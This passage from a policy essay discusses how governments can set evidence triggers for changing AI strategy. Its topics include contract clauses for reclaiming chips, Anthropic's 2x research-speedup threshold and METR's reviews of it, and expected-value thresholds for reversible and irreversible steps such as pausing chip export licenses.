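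Contracts limit how far a government can change course. If an American cloud company has promised an ally permanent use of 60,000 chips, the United States cannot reclaim them without breaking the promise, and other allies would notice. A government can reduce this problem by writing the signpost into the contract, for example with a clause that lets it reclaim a stated share of the chips if an independent evaluator confirms a takeoff. Customers would probably want a lower price in return.

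Signals can also cancel out. If a sign of fast takeoff raises its probability from 30% to 56%, an equally strong sign of gradual progress brings it back to 30%. Both camps can then cite new evidence for what they already believed. Faster research and falling prices have roughly this effect now, although they don't contradict each other. Research speed is evidence about takeoff, while prices are evidence about commoditization. Fast takeoff and commoditization could happen together, and a government that combines the two signals into a single score would miss that possibility.

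A government may act slowly even when it agrees on the evidence. The American AI export program designated its first packages almost 16 months after the president's order. If officials took three months to confirm a signal from December 2026 and another 16 months to set up a program, the program would begin around July 2028. Governments can impose restrictions much faster. The Commerce Department, for example, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models almost immediately. Signposts for starting new programs therefore have to give earlier warning than signposts for imposing restrictions.

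### Fixed triggers and judgment

The fixed trigger in Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard such triggers are to apply. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from growth in compute or other inputs.

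In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it called a speedup of more than 2x plausible, although it thought its central estimate, just below 2x, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

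METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

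With a fixed trigger of 2, a result of 2.03 requires a response and 1.97 does not, even though measurement error makes them practically the same. The company that has to respond also makes the first measurement, so it has a reason to prefer the lower number. An outside evaluator reduces this problem only if it can publish enough for others to check the result.

Sarma and colleagues argue against automatic "trip wires" in general. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute their meaning once AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues still want concrete triggers for *reassessment*, and suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research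 or can complete software projects of several weeks on its own.

The software trigger may be close. If the time horizon that METR measures, now about a work week, keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two weeks by about March 2027. A government that reviews its AI strategy once a year could easily not notice until many months later.

If a change of strategy depends on judgment alone, officials can always delay it by asking for one more study. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how AI is changing their research, such as staff productivity, but that neither has proposed limits that would apply once those figures reach a set level. Publishing the figures is useful, but it doesn't commit anyone to act on them.

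A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance what triggers a review but leave the response to judgment. For example, a government could require a decision within 30 days once the plausible range for research speed includes a doubling. Officials who decided not to act would have to explain why in writing and say what further evidence would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues would also base different policies on different evidence. Security measures should take effect when a dangerous capability exists, even in an unreleased model, while help for displaced workers can begin when there are signs of job losses, if the government has already set up the programs.

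### Stricter triggers for irreversible steps

How probable a forecast must be before a government acts on it depends on the possible gain and loss. If a step gains *G* when the forecast is right and loses *L* when it is wrong, the step is worthwhile once the probability that the forecast is right exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). The payoffs below are again illustrative.

| Step | Forecast behind it | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Probability needed |
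|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause new chip export licenses | Fast future | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Permanently cancel an ally's compute contract | Fast future | 10 | 15 | 60% |
| Deliver advanced chips to a rival | Gradual future | 5 | 30 | 86% |

After the update to 56%, the government should pause new licenses. It should also withhold the chips, because the chance of a gradual future is only 44% and officials cannot recall chips from a rival. If the forecast is wrong, the pause does little harm, since officials can lift it after a few months. The government should keep the contract, because an ally that loses its compute may never sign another.

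The trigger for an irreversible step should usually be even stricter, because the formula leaves out the value of what the government could learn by waiting. If a better measurement of research speed is due in three months, waiting for it keeps both choices open.

Different steps can therefore require different standards of evidence. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calling a trend a strong signal if there is less than a 5% chance of seeing it when nothing has changed, a moderate signal at 5% to 15%, and a weak signal at 15% to 25%. A weak signal can justify research and preparation, but large, lasting investments normally need a stronger one. When the Dutch planners saw early signs that sea level might rise faster than they had assumed, they commissioned more research and left the building plan unchanged.

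But the effects of waiting can be irreversible too. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that a government may have to act on a weak signal if flood defenses take 20 to 30 years to build and the danger is growing. A government planning for AI faces a similar problem with a power line that takes ten years to build. Getting permits early would save some of that time, but a government that expects little warning of a takeoff may have to start building before it is confident that it needs the line.
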